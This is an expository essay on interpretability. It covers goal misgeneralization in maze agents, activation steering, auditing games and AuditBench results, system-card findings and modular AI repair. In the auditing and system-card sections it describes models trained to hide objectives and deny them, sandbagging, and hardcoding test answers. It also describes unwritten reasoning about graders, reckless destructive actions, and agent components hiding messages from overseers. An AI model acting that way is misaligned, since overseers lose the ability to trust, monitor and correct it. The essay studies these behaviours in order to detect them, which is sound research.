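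Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one it was trained on. A mouse that got stuck against the walls would have been a failure of capability instead. They consider goal misgeneralization more dangerous because a competent agent can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, whereas an incompetent one only causes accidents.

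Other games gave similar results. In CoinRun, the coin was at the right-hand end of every training level, and the agent later ran past coins placed elsewhere to reach the end. In a game with keys and chests, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce during training, so collecting them always helped. When keys were plentiful, the agent gathered all of them before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward. In another maze, the training target was a yellow line, so the reward did not distinguish colour from shape. When the agent then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

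The CoinRun agent had two parts, an actor that chose its moves and a critic that predicted future reward. They learned different substitutes for the coin, so studying the critic to find out what the actor was pursuing would have given the wrong answer.

More varied training reduces the problem. When 2% of the CoinRun levels had randomly placed coins, the agent was much more likely to go for the coin. The maze agent needed more variation, and kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large region. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilds the maze with an adjustable share of randomly placed cheese. The regret in its title is the gap between the best possible score and the agent's score. A mouse that always runs to the corner has high regret in mazes where the cheese is far from that corner, so training that concentrates on high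 regret would keep returning to those mazes. Designers still have to think of varying the cheese's location, unless inspecting the agent reveals the wrong goal first.

### Inside the maze network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one of Langosco and colleagues' networks, which had been trained with cheese placed anywhere in the top right five-by-five squares. They first observed it in about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so neither "its goal is the corner" nor "its goal is the cheese" describes the network well.

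Three distances, including the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, were enough to predict correctly in 82.4% of mazes whether the mouse would reach the cheese. Even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps, the mouse was more likely to reach cheese that was closer in a straight line. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the maze affects which one it pursues.

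They then examined the activations about halfway through the network, which form 128 channels. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. In eleven channels, the high values moved with the cheese. The label "position of the cheese" therefore passed the first test of a faithful label, which is whether it predicts when the component is active.

The second test is whether altering the component has the predicted effect. The researchers ran the network on another maze, copied the values of the eleven channels, and pasted them into its run on the original maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the two mazes, the mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. If the channels carried only the position of the cheese, the move would not have changed in the second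 case, so the label is mostly right but incomplete.

The researchers also tried a much smaller change, setting just one of the network's 32,768 activations at this stage, in channel 55, to a large positive value. The mouse then often headed for the matching spot in the maze and ignored the real cheese. Spots far from the route to the top right corner were harder to turn into targets.

Mini and colleagues measured how well the edits steered the network to a spot by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of each move along the direct path there. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average over all reachable spots was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. Putting real cheese on the spot worked better than either edit. The network must therefore have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers had not found, which shows that a component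 can pass both tests and still be only part of the mechanism.

The researchers also built a "cheese vector" by subtraction:

v = activations with cheese − activations without cheese

Subtracting the cheese vector v from the network's activations made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it made no difference. Adding a vector for the top right corner drew the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. If these vectors simply set how strongly the network pursued a goal, we might expect adding and subtracting to work for both. Mini and colleagues note that subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as preventing the network from detecting cheese at that spot. The edit may therefore have changed the network's representation of where the cheese was, rather than how strongly it pursued cheese.

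### What it means for a network to have a goal

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) uses the term "propositional attitude" for a stance towards a statement about the world, such as believing that it is raining or wanting it to rain. A goal is an attitude of wanting. Finding the concepts active in a network doesn't reveal its attitudes. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the network might represent killing humans or not killing them. If it represents an earthquake, it matters a great deal whether it has registered that one happened or is aiming to cause one.

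Chalmers proposes thought logging, a long-term project in which a second system would list an AI's attitudes as they arise. A chess program's log might contain the goal of winning, then a judgement, with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move wins, then the goal of making that move. For the mouse, we would want to know whether an entry about the top right corner is a goal or a judgement. A mouse that wants cheese and assumes it is in the corner would run to the same place as a mouse that wants to reach the corner.

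Current tools aren't well suited to finding goals:

- Training a probe takes examples with known answers. Researchers know where the cheese is in each maze, but they have no list of a network's goals to train a probe on.
- Sparse autoencoders mostly find concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature that is active when the model is being sycophantic. As Chalmers points out, a model can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, let alone the goal.
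- Written reasoning comes in whole sentences and sometimes states goals outright, but it often misdescribes or omits what drove the answer.

Goals can also be inactive. Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment from standing ones, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. A network would encode active attitudes in its activations and standing ones in its weights. If a model's goal becomes active only in rare circumstances, someone inspecting its activations during ordinary tests may see no trace of it.

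Philosophers disagree about whether a goal is something inside a system. Donald Davidson wanted to work out people's beliefs and desires from their behaviour alone. Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" belongs to the same tradition. It treats a system as having beliefs and goals because this lets us predict what the system will do. On the simplest version of this view, having a goal is just behaving as the goal predicts. Chalmers reports that such views have gradually lost favour to approaches like David Lewis's, which start from all the physical facts about a person, including facts about the brain. For AI systems, the equivalent facts are the weights and activations, which researchers can record almost completely.

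Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization in a way that fits the behavioural view. They compare two explanations of an agent's path. One is that the agent is pursuing some reward R, which gives the path the probability

p_agent(path) = Σ p(path | R) × η(R)

where the sum runs over possible rewards and η(R) is how plausible each was beforehand. The other is that the agent is a mere device, a policy that isn't optimising anything, and a similar sum gives p_device(path). If p_agent is larger on average and the agent scores badly in the new environment, it has misgeneralized. The term p(path | R) × η(R) then shows which rewards best explain the path. Nothing in the definition refers to the network's internals.

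Several rewards may explain the same path equally well. The CoinRun agent might have been heading right or towards the tall wall at the end of the level, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments before they could favour the first explanation. A defender of the behavioural view can reply that the agent's goal also depends on what it would do in levels that nobody has built. Both sides may then agree about which goal the agent has, but that leaves open the practical question of whether an inspector can discover it without building those levels.

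The eleven cheese channels suggest that this is partly possible. Mini and colleagues used them to predict how an edit would redirect the mouse, which is hard to explain if nothing in the network corresponds to its goals. But the researchers already knew from the mouse's behaviour that it sometimes went for cheese, and they could see the whole maze. Nobody has yet shown that an inspector could correctly predict the goal by reading the channels before seeing how the mouse behaves.

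We can check a network's goals without assuming it has a mind. Chalmers suggests speaking of goals and models in a thin sense, in which even a thermostat aims at a temperature. This sense is enough for safety work, because a thermostat set too high will overheat the house whether or not it wants anything.

### Finding the goal and replacing it

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in 2022 that researchers might overwrite a system's goal once they could find it, an approach he called "retargeting the search". He expects capable systems to contain a general search process that takes a target and looks for ways to reach it. Researchers would find where the target is stored and replace it with the one they wanted. They would then not need to train a new goal into the system through rewards, which can be ambiguous about the intended goal.

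The delivery robot would be easy to retarget because an engineer would only have to change the weights in its reward function. For a trained network, the proposal assumes that the search and the target are separate, that the search reads its target from the place the researchers found, and that the network has a concept close enough to what the researchers want. Finding where the target is stored would not help if the network had no representation of "what the customer would approve of" to put there.

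Editing channel 55 was a modest version of retargeting, and it shows what can go wrong. The edit only partly worked because other parts of the network also track the cheese. The network also has more than one goal, so replacing the cheese goal would leave its tendency to head for the corner. And if the channel records where the cheese is, the edit gave the mouse a false location without changing what it pursues. That would make the edit fragile, because a more capable system might detect that the cheese isn't there and resume searching for it.

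Still, a small maze network is poor evidence against a proposal about much more capable systems. Wentworth argues that such systems will have a general search process because it is useful on many tasks, and a network that only has to get a mouse through a maze may not need one. Whether the proposal works depends on what researchers find in larger models.

### A game with a hidden objective

A language model's goals are harder to study than those of a mouse in a maze, because nobody can see the model's whole environment. One solution is to train a model to have a chosen objective and see whether other people can discover it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They tried to give a model the objective of exploiting flaws in the reward models that developers use in training. They trained it on documents describing such flaws, then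 trained it to exploit some of them. They also trained it not to admit what it was doing.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three teams, which had the model's weights and training data, found it. Between them they used sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not find it. Amodei reports in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively. He is the chief executive of Anthropic, which ran the game.

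The game showed that investigators can uncover an objective that a model has learned to conceal. It is weaker evidence for interpretability, because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, and the data contained documents about the flaws the model exploited. A developer auditing its own model would also have the training data, but if a goal arose unintentionally, no document would describe it. With only four teams and one model, the result could also depend heavily on who was on which team, and the same people can't play again once they know the answer.

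### Comparing tools on 56 models

Software can audit models for hidden behaviours repeatedly. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 such behaviours, and had an AI agent investigate them. The behaviours include flattering every user, slightly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The researchers trained four models for each behaviour. Two learned it from conversations that demonstrated it and two from documents that described it, and in each pair one model was trained more strongly against confessing.

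The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses and succeeded if any matched the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of target and tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most useful tools used another AI model to write many varied prompts and collected the target's responses, without using the target's internals. The best one had the target continue plain text outside the usual chat format, and with it the agent succeeded in 58.0% of runs. The agent succeeded in 53.2% of runs with a similar tool that had the target write the user's next message, and in 51.6% with one that had it continue an answer someone else had begun.

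Tools that read or altered activations had mixed results. With the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents, but made little difference on models that had learned from conversations. With the stronger training, agents that had these tools did slightly worse than agents with only chat. When one tool steered the target's activations towards honesty, success fell to 22.3%, as the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time on these false confessions.

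Sparse autoencoders made little difference overall but sometimes helped a lot. One model argued against AI regulation when users asked about specific laws. On the version that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the agent found this behavior in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder. It asked about policy because it saw active features related to AI governance and criticism of government. But with two of the tools that only wrote prompts, the agent succeeded in 15 runs. No tool that read activations helped expose the model that was partial to Anthropic's researchers. The agent found that behavior by having the target write users' messages, because the target repeatedly wrote as people who claimed to work at Anthropic.

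The agent could fail even with good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder gave the agent a strong hint by picking out features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap. A more capable investigator might close some of it, so the results reflect this agent's ability to use the information in the activations more than how much information is there.

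The targets may also have been unusually easy to examine with tools that read activations. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that brief, narrow training can leave clear traces in a model's representations, while a goal that develops gradually might be more diffuse. Their agent also started with the information that every target had a hidden behavior, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an investigator would report one in a model that has none.

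One reason not to rely on chat alone is that a model that does badly on purpose can look just like one that is doing its best. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, in an earlier auditing game, Taylor and colleagues (2025) found that access to inputs and outputs was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

### Internal evidence in system cards

Developers now use some of these methods on models they intend to release and publish the results in system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities, risks and safety tests. Anthropic used behavioural tests to compare Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, with other models. Mythos 5 did about as well as the earlier Opus 4.8, slightly worse than Mythos Preview and better than all other previous Claude models. It still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve what a user wanted. Anthropic's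 interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware that these actions were transgressive while it carried them out.

Knowing whether a model recognises that it is breaking a rule helps developers work out what to fix. If a model deletes someone's files without realising that this is off limits, developers can try to teach it the limits. If it represents the deletion as a violation and goes ahead anyway, the problem is different. But in Chalmers's terms, awareness of breaking a rule is closer to a belief than a goal, so detecting it doesn't show whether the model was trying to please the user, finish the task or do something else.

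Internal evidence seems to have been more important for Mythos Preview. According to *Section 4a*, part of an outside summary of that model's card, Anthropic's tools regularly found representations of rule violation, concealment and strategic manipulation during the model's transgressive actions, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of them. The model also occasionally worked out how a grader would score it without writing this down. Anthropic found no coherent misaligned goals, but judged that the remaining risks were not negligible. The signs of concealment are good evidence that examining a model's internals can tell developers more than reading its reasoning alone. The failure to find coherent misaligned goals is harder to interpret, because we would need to know how likely the tools were to detect them.

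Peiris (2026) questions the emotion labels Anthropic used in studying Mythos Preview. Anthropic's two main toolkits were sparse autoencoder features and "emotion vectors", which are directions in the activations named after human emotions. Peiris observes that the system card doesn't report results from both toolkits for the episodes that matter most for alignment, so the published results fit two explanations. The vectors may track something that functions as an emotion and drives the model's behaviour, or they may be projections of a richer representation of the model's situation onto a few human categories. Peiris suggests applying the emotion probes to the episodes of strategic concealment, where the two explanations could predict different results. The right fix would depend on which explanation is correct, since reducing "desperation" does little good if the direction merely reflects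 that the model is in a difficult situation.

Some assessments judge a model's alignment partly by comparing it with another model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, notes that the company had already assessed the more capable Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 shows no new concerning alignment properties. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but if both models shared a fault that both assessments missed, the second verdict would repeat the first one's error.

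OpenAI put much weight on monitoring what its models do and write. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI describes monitoring complete records of the model's activity, including its written reasoning, and requiring the model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution to the alignment section that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. It said readers should weigh that absence alongside the remaining failures, the signs that the model recognises tests, and the limits of monitoring.

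The revised card also has a section on "verbalized metagaming", which is when a model reasons in writing about how its work will be graded. This measure can't count reasoning about grading that a model doesn't write down. Anthropic's tools reportedly detected such unwritten reasoning in Mythos Preview, so developers might want to examine activations as well as text. Astra is a different company's model, and the Mythos Preview finding doesn't show that Astra has hidden reasoning too.

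Internal methods may also help when a model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic investigated this evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, according to the model's system card. If researchers can find the direction in a model's activations that represents "this is a test", they can suppress it and run the test again. Hua and colleagues (2025) used similar steering to make models act as if they were in real use. If the model behaves worse after the change, that would suggest the original result was too favourable. If its behaviour stays the same, the model may be well behaved, or the researchers may have suppressed the wrong direction.

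### Whether inspection could rule out deception

The most ambitious hope for these methods is that developers could inspect a model before release and learn whether it is deceiving them. Amodei argues that behaviour is an unreliable guide because the model may be acting deceptively, and compares relying on it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He wants a "brain scan" that would very probably reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Anthropic aims for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, although Amodei's own bet in 2025 was that a dependable scan would take five to ten years.

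Some situations are also impossible to stage. Suppose a system would turn harmful only on seeing the prime factors of a certain enormous number. Testers who can't factor the number can't show the system those factors. More ordinary situations may be impossible to stage too, because a widely used system changes how people behave and so creates conditions that didn't exist during testing. If the first serious failure could be catastrophic, developers can't safely wait for it and then make corrections. They need to learn something about the system's likely behaviour from its structure.

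This is a strong argument that behavioural tests are insufficient, but inspection may not be sufficient either, because the tools for it also have serious gaps. Amodei reports that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so the features Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet cover at most about 3% of them. The missing concepts may mostly be rare and unimportant, but a goal that a model seldom acts on might well be rare too. Models can also be trained so that internal detectors fail, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) lists among the difficulties for lie detection.

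It is also hard to measure how good the tools are. To find out how often a detector misses deception, researchers need models they know to be deceptive, and at present they mostly have to make them, as in the auditing games. Suppose a detector caught all 56 of AuditBench's models. Even if we treated these as independent cases, which overstates the evidence because they cover only 14 behaviours, we could not rule out at the usual 95% confidence level that the detector misses one deceptive model in twenty. Ruling out a miss rate of one in a thousand would take about 3,000 successes in a row. Even then, the result would apply only to models whose deception resembled the kind researchers had planted.

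A positive finding is easier to use than a negative one. If an inspector sees signs of concealment while a model edits a file, someone can check the file. In AuditBench, a feature led the agent to ask about AI regulation, and the proof came from the model's answers rather than the feature. When a search finds nothing, the inspector has no lead to check and can't tell whether the search missed something.

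This leaves a more modest case for inspection, as one check among several. How much it adds depends on whether it misses the same models as the other checks. Suppose one model in ten conceals a dangerous goal, and behavioural tests catch 80% of those models without false alarms. A model that passes then has a 2.2% chance of concealing a dangerous goal. Adding an internal check that catches only 30% of such models lowers the chance to 1.5% for a model that passes both, if the two checks' misses are unrelated. An internal check that catches 80% would lower it to 0.4% under the same condition, but would leave it at 2.2% if it missed exactly the same models as the behavioural tests.

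A weak check can therefore be worth having, especially if it costs little. Developers could run a probe on everything a model does and pass only the suspicious cases to a slower and more expensive reviewer. But nobody has shown that the probe's misses are unrelated to those of other checks. In AuditBench, the agent with a sparse autoencoder did worst on some of the models on which chat also failed, namely those trained most strongly against confessing. Researchers could measure the overlap by counting how often a tool that reads activations exposes each planted behaviour when the best prompting tools have failed.

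## Modular AI systems and the repair of their parts

When a neural network makes a mistake, developers usually collect more labelled examples and train it further, which *A Base Camp for Scaling AI* describes as "a clumsy tool for a delicate task". The examples are expensive, and the training can turn right answers into wrong ones and may not fix the original mistake. A mechanic who knows that a delivery robot's perception part misjudges distances at night can simply fit a better part and leave everything else alone. This works only if the rest of the robot still functions as before, so the case for interpretability as an aid to repair also depends on modularity.

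### Rooms, watches and a clicking safe

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) calls a system nearly decomposable if the components within each part interact strongly but the parts interact only weakly with one another. Each part then behaves almost independently over short periods, and over long periods depends only on the aggregate behavior of the others.

Simon's example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through, with good insulation between the rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, each room evens out within hours, but the building as a whole takes days. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to track the temperatures. Let r be the rate at which heat flows between two cubicles for each degree of difference. The building is nearly decomposable if r is below some small number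 ε for every pair of cubicles in different rooms. Since someone has to choose ε, modularity is a matter of degree. The robot's distance reading is like the single thermometer, because the planner needs only that number, not the many activations behind it.

Simon shows what such a structure is worth with a parable about two watchmakers, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Tempus builds his as a single assembly, which falls to pieces whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora makes stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch, so an interruption spoils only the subassembly in his hands. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption while either man adds a part. Tempus completes about 44 watches in every million attempts, while Hora completes nine in ten of his subassemblies. Hora has to complete 111 of them for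 each watch, but an interruption costs him the work on about 5 parts, compared with 100 for Tempus. Simon multiplies the three ratios:

(1/111) × (100/5) × (0.99¹⁰ / 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) ≈ 4,000

Tempus therefore takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch, or about 2,000 times as long if we count the work that goes into Hora's completed subassemblies. Even the smaller difference is enough to put Tempus out of business.

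Separate parts also make faults easier to find. Simon imagines a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who can only test whole combinations needs about fifty billion billion tries on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, he needs about 500. An engineer can similarly narrow her search by checking any part whose output she can test without running the rest of the system.

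A watchmaker can see where a subassembly ends, but software designers have to choose where to divide a program. In 1972, the computer scientist David Parnas proposed that each module should hide a design decision from the others, which use the module only through an interface that doesn't reveal the decision. The robot's perception module, for example, could hide the choice of sensor. If its interface supplies only a distance in metres, designers can replace the cameras with laser range finders without changing the planner. If the planner also read the brightness of the camera image, they would have to rebuild the planner too.

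### Separate parts and readable parts

A system can be modular without being interpretable. Suppose one network compresses a robot's camera images into 512 numbers and another turns these numbers into wheel commands. If the designers fix which 512 numbers each image should produce, they can replace either network without changing the other, even though nobody knows what any of the numbers means.

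A readable system may have parts that depend heavily on one another. For example, a formula that predicts delivery time from route length and the number of road crossings is easy to read. But longer routes usually have more crossings, so an engineer who removes crossings from the formula also has to change the weight on length.

*A Base Camp for Scaling AI* claims in its abstract that modularity requires both interpretability and the ability to correct errors without introducing new ones. Its introduction is more cautious about whether interpretability is necessary. The example of the robot with 512 unlabelled numbers supports the cautious version, because a mechanic with a spare copy of each network could find the faulty one by replacing them one at a time. If she could interpret the networks, she would need fewer swaps.

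Even a readable change can affect several parts of the paper's system. The system's detector of an intention to buy consists of 24 language patterns, 19 of which use the same list of noun categories, such as food, vehicles and software. Adding a category to that list changes all 19 patterns at once. When the teacher replaced "buy" with the more general "get", some patterns improved and others produced many false alarms. The teacher could edit each pattern separately, so the final version uses "get" in some patterns and "buy" in others.

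### What one repair is worth

If engineers can trace a fault to one part and change that part without disturbing the others, the repair takes less work than rebuilding the system. It is also safer, because whatever already worked will still work.

Interpretability helps mostly with tracing a fault to a part. To find out that the robot's perception part is at fault, an engineer has to know that its output is supposed to be a distance, so that she can check it against a tape measurement. She can replace the part without understanding its interior if she knows its interface. Replacing it may also affect other parts, depending on how they use its output, and she can't tell that from a label such as "distance to pedestrians".

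Suppose the robot completes a delivery properly only if its perception part, reward function and planner all do their jobs, and each does so 90% of the time, independently of the others. The robot then succeeds in

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9%

of deliveries. If the engineers raise the perception part to 99%, the robot succeeds in

0.99 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 80.2%

of them, so one repair removes just over a quarter of the failures. Even a perfect perception part would bring the total only to 81%, and after that the engineers would have to work on something else.

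The gain can vanish if the planner has adapted to the old part's errors. Suppose the planner was trained with a perception part that read every distance half a metre too short. It learned that a reading of half a metre is safe, because the pedestrian is really a metre away. With an accurate perception part, the same planner passes people at half a metre. If this cuts the planner's success rate from 90% to about 82%, the robot does no better than before the repair, and if the rate falls further, it does worse.

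Sculley and colleagues at Google warned in 2015 that machine-learning systems are full of dependencies between their parts, a problem they summed up as "changing anything changes everything". A change to one of a model's inputs can alter how the model should use all the others. Engineers also train models to correct the errors of earlier models, and improving an earlier model may then make the whole system worse.

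### When retraining doesn't help

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) show in *Fixes That Fail* that retraining the planner with the new perception part may not be enough to fix the problem. They define a self-defeating improvement as a change that makes one model better at its own task but makes a second model that depends on it worse, even after engineers retrain the second model.

They trace this to three sources of error. Suppose v is the model that someone improves and w is the model that uses its output. The gap between w's performance and the best possible performance is

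error due to v + error due to w's form + error due to w's training

and any of these can grow when v improves. The error due to v grows if the test of v rewards the wrong thing. A new perception part might be far better at 50 metres and slightly worse at one metre, so that it scores higher on average although the planner needs the short distances most. Wu and colleagues give the example of an image model that learns to tell cats from dogs. An improved version might represent all dogs alike, which would harm a second model that uses those representations to identify breeds.

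The error due to w's form grows if w is too simple to use the better information from v. In one illustration, v places points on a plane and w separates them into two classes with a straight line. The improved v puts the points closer to their true positions, but the boundary between the classes is then curved, so no straight line separates them as well as before. The error due to w's training grows if the new boundary is harder to learn from the available examples. In another illustration, w could represent the right curve but has only six labelled points to learn it from.

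A model that depends on two others can get worse in other ways when one of them is improved. Suppose the robot has a camera and a laser whose errors are always opposite, so that when one reads 20 centimetres too long, the other reads 20 centimetres too short, and their average is exact. If an improved camera had smaller errors that were unrelated to the laser's, the planner could no longer cancel them by averaging. An improved camera can also harm the system if its errors become too similar to the laser's, because comparing the two sensors then reveals fewer mistakes.

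Wu and colleagues also report self-defeating improvements in a realistic system that detects cars and pedestrians in images from paired cameras. This result doesn't show how common such cases are, and the researchers note that improving one model often improves those that depend on it. They attribute the exceptions to learned models lacking the explicit specification that an ordinary software module has. For example, the robot's interface specifies a distance in metres, but not which errors the planner may rely on.

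Engineers could avoid some of these problems by training all the models together, but Wu and colleagues explain that this is often impractical. A system may contain thousands of models, some of which belong to outside suppliers or need retraining every few hours, and some types of model can't be trained jointly at all.

### Letting people stand in for a better part

Engineers can estimate how much a repair would help by having people do the part's job before building the repair. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, tried this on a system that captioned photographs in three stages. A visual detector listed words for the photograph's contents from a vocabulary of 1,000. A language model, without access to the photograph, turned these words into 500 likely captions. A reranker then compared the captions with the photograph and picked the best.

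An image captioning system wrote captions for 1,000 photographs, and online workers judged only 57.8% of the captions satisfactory. The researchers then had workers correct the output of one stage at a time. Workers added or removed objects and activities in the detector's list, struck out the language model's captions that made no sense or read badly, or chose among the reranker's top ten captions. The researchers fed each correction back into the system, ran the remaining stages and had workers judge the new captions. Correcting the detector improved the results by 18%, correcting the language model by 3%, and correcting the reranker by 27%. The system's designers had assumed that the detector was the better part to work on.

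The figure for the language model is surprisingly low, given that the workers had struck out a quarter of the system's top-ranked captions. Perhaps the next caption on the list was often no better. The corrections did carry over to other photographs, and together they ruled out 16.1% of the top captions in a set of more than 40,000.

Some errors had no single source. One caption mentioned a blender that wasn't in the photograph. The detector had given "blender" a low score of 0.57, the language model had written an implausible sentence with it anyway, and the reranker had selected that sentence. In another case, a correction made the caption worse. The detector had wrongly listed a computer in a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses. After the computer was removed from the list, the language model still gave a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses and produced a caption about a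 person.

Nushi and colleagues recommend correcting several stages at once to find such dependencies, since repairing two stages together may help a great deal even if repairing either one alone achieves nothing. But testing every combination of corrected and uncorrected stages soon takes a lot of work, because three stages have 8 combinations and ten have 1,024.

This is some of the most direct evidence that readable parts help with repair. The method requires separate stages whose inputs and outputs people can understand. The workers could not have corrected a list of 512 unlabelled numbers. Replacing a part with a person shows how much a better part would help, but someone still has to build that part, and its errors may differ from a person's.

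### Modules that don't live up to their names

The workers in Nushi and colleagues' study could see what each stage produced. Engineers who see only a diagram of the system may assume that each part does what its name says, and neural module networks show why this is risky. These systems answer a question by assembling small networks, called modules, to match the question's structure. For "Are there more dogs than cats?", a system might use one module to find the dogs, another to find the cats, a third to count each group and a fourth to compare the counts.

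In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) found that the modules' outputs differed from what their roles implied, even though such networks are highly accurate. This can happen when a network is trained only on final answers. If the module for finding dogs always includes one dog too many, the counting module can learn to subtract one, and the answer will still be right. If an engineer then installs a perfect dog finder, the system will get worse, because the counting module will still subtract one.

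Subramanian and colleagues made the modules' behaviour match their names much more closely, with minimal loss of accuracy, by supervising the modules' intermediate outputs and choosing different module designs. This is encouraging for the argument from repair, because it suggests that developers can get faithfully labelled modules without giving up much performance. However, someone has to provide the extra supervision, as with the concept labels for knee x-rays.

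### Tracing faults among language-model agents

Many newer systems consist of several language-model agents that work on a task together. One might plan the work, another search the web and a third write code. The agents usually exchange messages in ordinary language, and people can read every message, so it should be easy to find out which agent made a task fail.

When a system made up of several AI agents fails at a task, it is hard to tell which agent caused the failure and at which step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected records of failed tasks from 127 such systems and marked the agent and step responsible for each failure. They then tested three automated methods of identifying them. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing. Even OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's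 R1, leading reasoning models at the time, were not accurate enough to be useful in practice.

Those models are now old, and newer ones may do much better. Researchers have also tried other approaches. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of such systems, lists about ten papers on the problem. Some turn the flat record of messages into a graph of causes, and one uses spectrum analysis, a debugging technique that compares what happened in failed and successful runs. Another generates errors automatically, so researchers know where each failure began.

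An error may not look like one when it occurs. Suppose the search agent reports last year's price for a flight, the planner fails to check it, and the coding agent uses it in an otherwise correct spreadsheet. Each message seems reasonable, and the wrong total appears only at the end. It is also debatable whether the search agent or the planner is to blame, since either could have prevented the failure.

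Engineers can apply Nushi and colleagues' approach by correcting one message and letting the agents continue from that point. Because language models often give different answers to the same input, a single rerun is weak evidence. If the agents succeed in 3 of 10 reruns without the correction and in 9 of 10 with it, the engineers have good reason to think the message mattered. These tests take far more resources than reading the record, so it still helps if engineers can first use the record to narrow down which messages to test.

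### Agents made of readable exchanges

Some AI safety researchers want to build very capable agents out of parts for the same reason that a mechanic wants a modular robot. The philosopher Carlsmith discusses this approach, called open agency, which builds more transparent agents out of opaque machine-learning components. The most prominent version relies on the written reasoning that current models produce before they act. Eric Drexler has proposed a broader version, in which many narrow systems combine to do what a single general agent would do.

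Carlsmith compares a modular AI agent to a corporation, which also makes plans and pursues goals. A corporation is in some ways easier to inspect than a human brain, even though it contains many brains, because its employees write memos about what they plan to do and why. If those memos faithfully reflect what drives the corporation, an inspector can learn its strategy by reading them. Similarly, an inspector could read the messages between an AI agent's planner and its other parts, reject bad plans, and replace the planner if it kept producing them.

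The memos may not be faithful, though. Carlsmith notes that current models' written reasoning already often fails to reflect how they reached their answers, as Anthropic's tools suggested for Mythos Preview. He also doubts whether a system could reach the highest levels of capability while thinking mainly in concepts that people understand.

He worries more that the parts themselves could be dangerous. A component with its own goals might misbehave alone or in cooperation with others. Components could hide messages in innocent-looking text or in a shared memory. They might even coordinate without communicating, if each could work out how the others were likely to reason.

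Carlsmith describes two ways to reduce this risk. The first is to use only components too limited to scheme. He suggests that the overseers of a corporation built entirely from copies of GPT-4, with every message in readable text, might be fairly confident that no component was planning to betray them. The second, for more capable components, is to make secret communication harder. Developers could paraphrase every message to destroy hidden codes and close all other channels. They could also change the written reasoning to check that the agent's behaviour changes accordingly, just as they could lower the robot's distance reading by hand to see whether the robot slows down.

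Paraphrasing a component's messages removes a hidden code only if the code is in the wording. If the component conveys hidden information by choosing which true facts to report, the paraphrase will preserve that information. Paraphrasing also doesn't address agents that never need to communicate.

### Sound parts and an unsound whole

Wentworth, who proposed retargeting the search, objects that a system can be uninterpretable even when all its parts and the connections between them are interpretable. An engineer may understand how transistors work, how to wire them into a processor, how to write software for it, and how to program and train a neural network, yet have little idea of what goes on inside the trained network.

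Safety has the same problem. People could watch every logic gate in a computer and confirm that none did anything suspicious, yet the program could still do harm. Similarly, tools without goals can combine to form an agent that has them. Wentworth's objection applies most strongly to plans that divide the work very finely, such as hiring ten thousand researchers to interpret one small circuit each, because more of the problem then lies in how the pieces combine.

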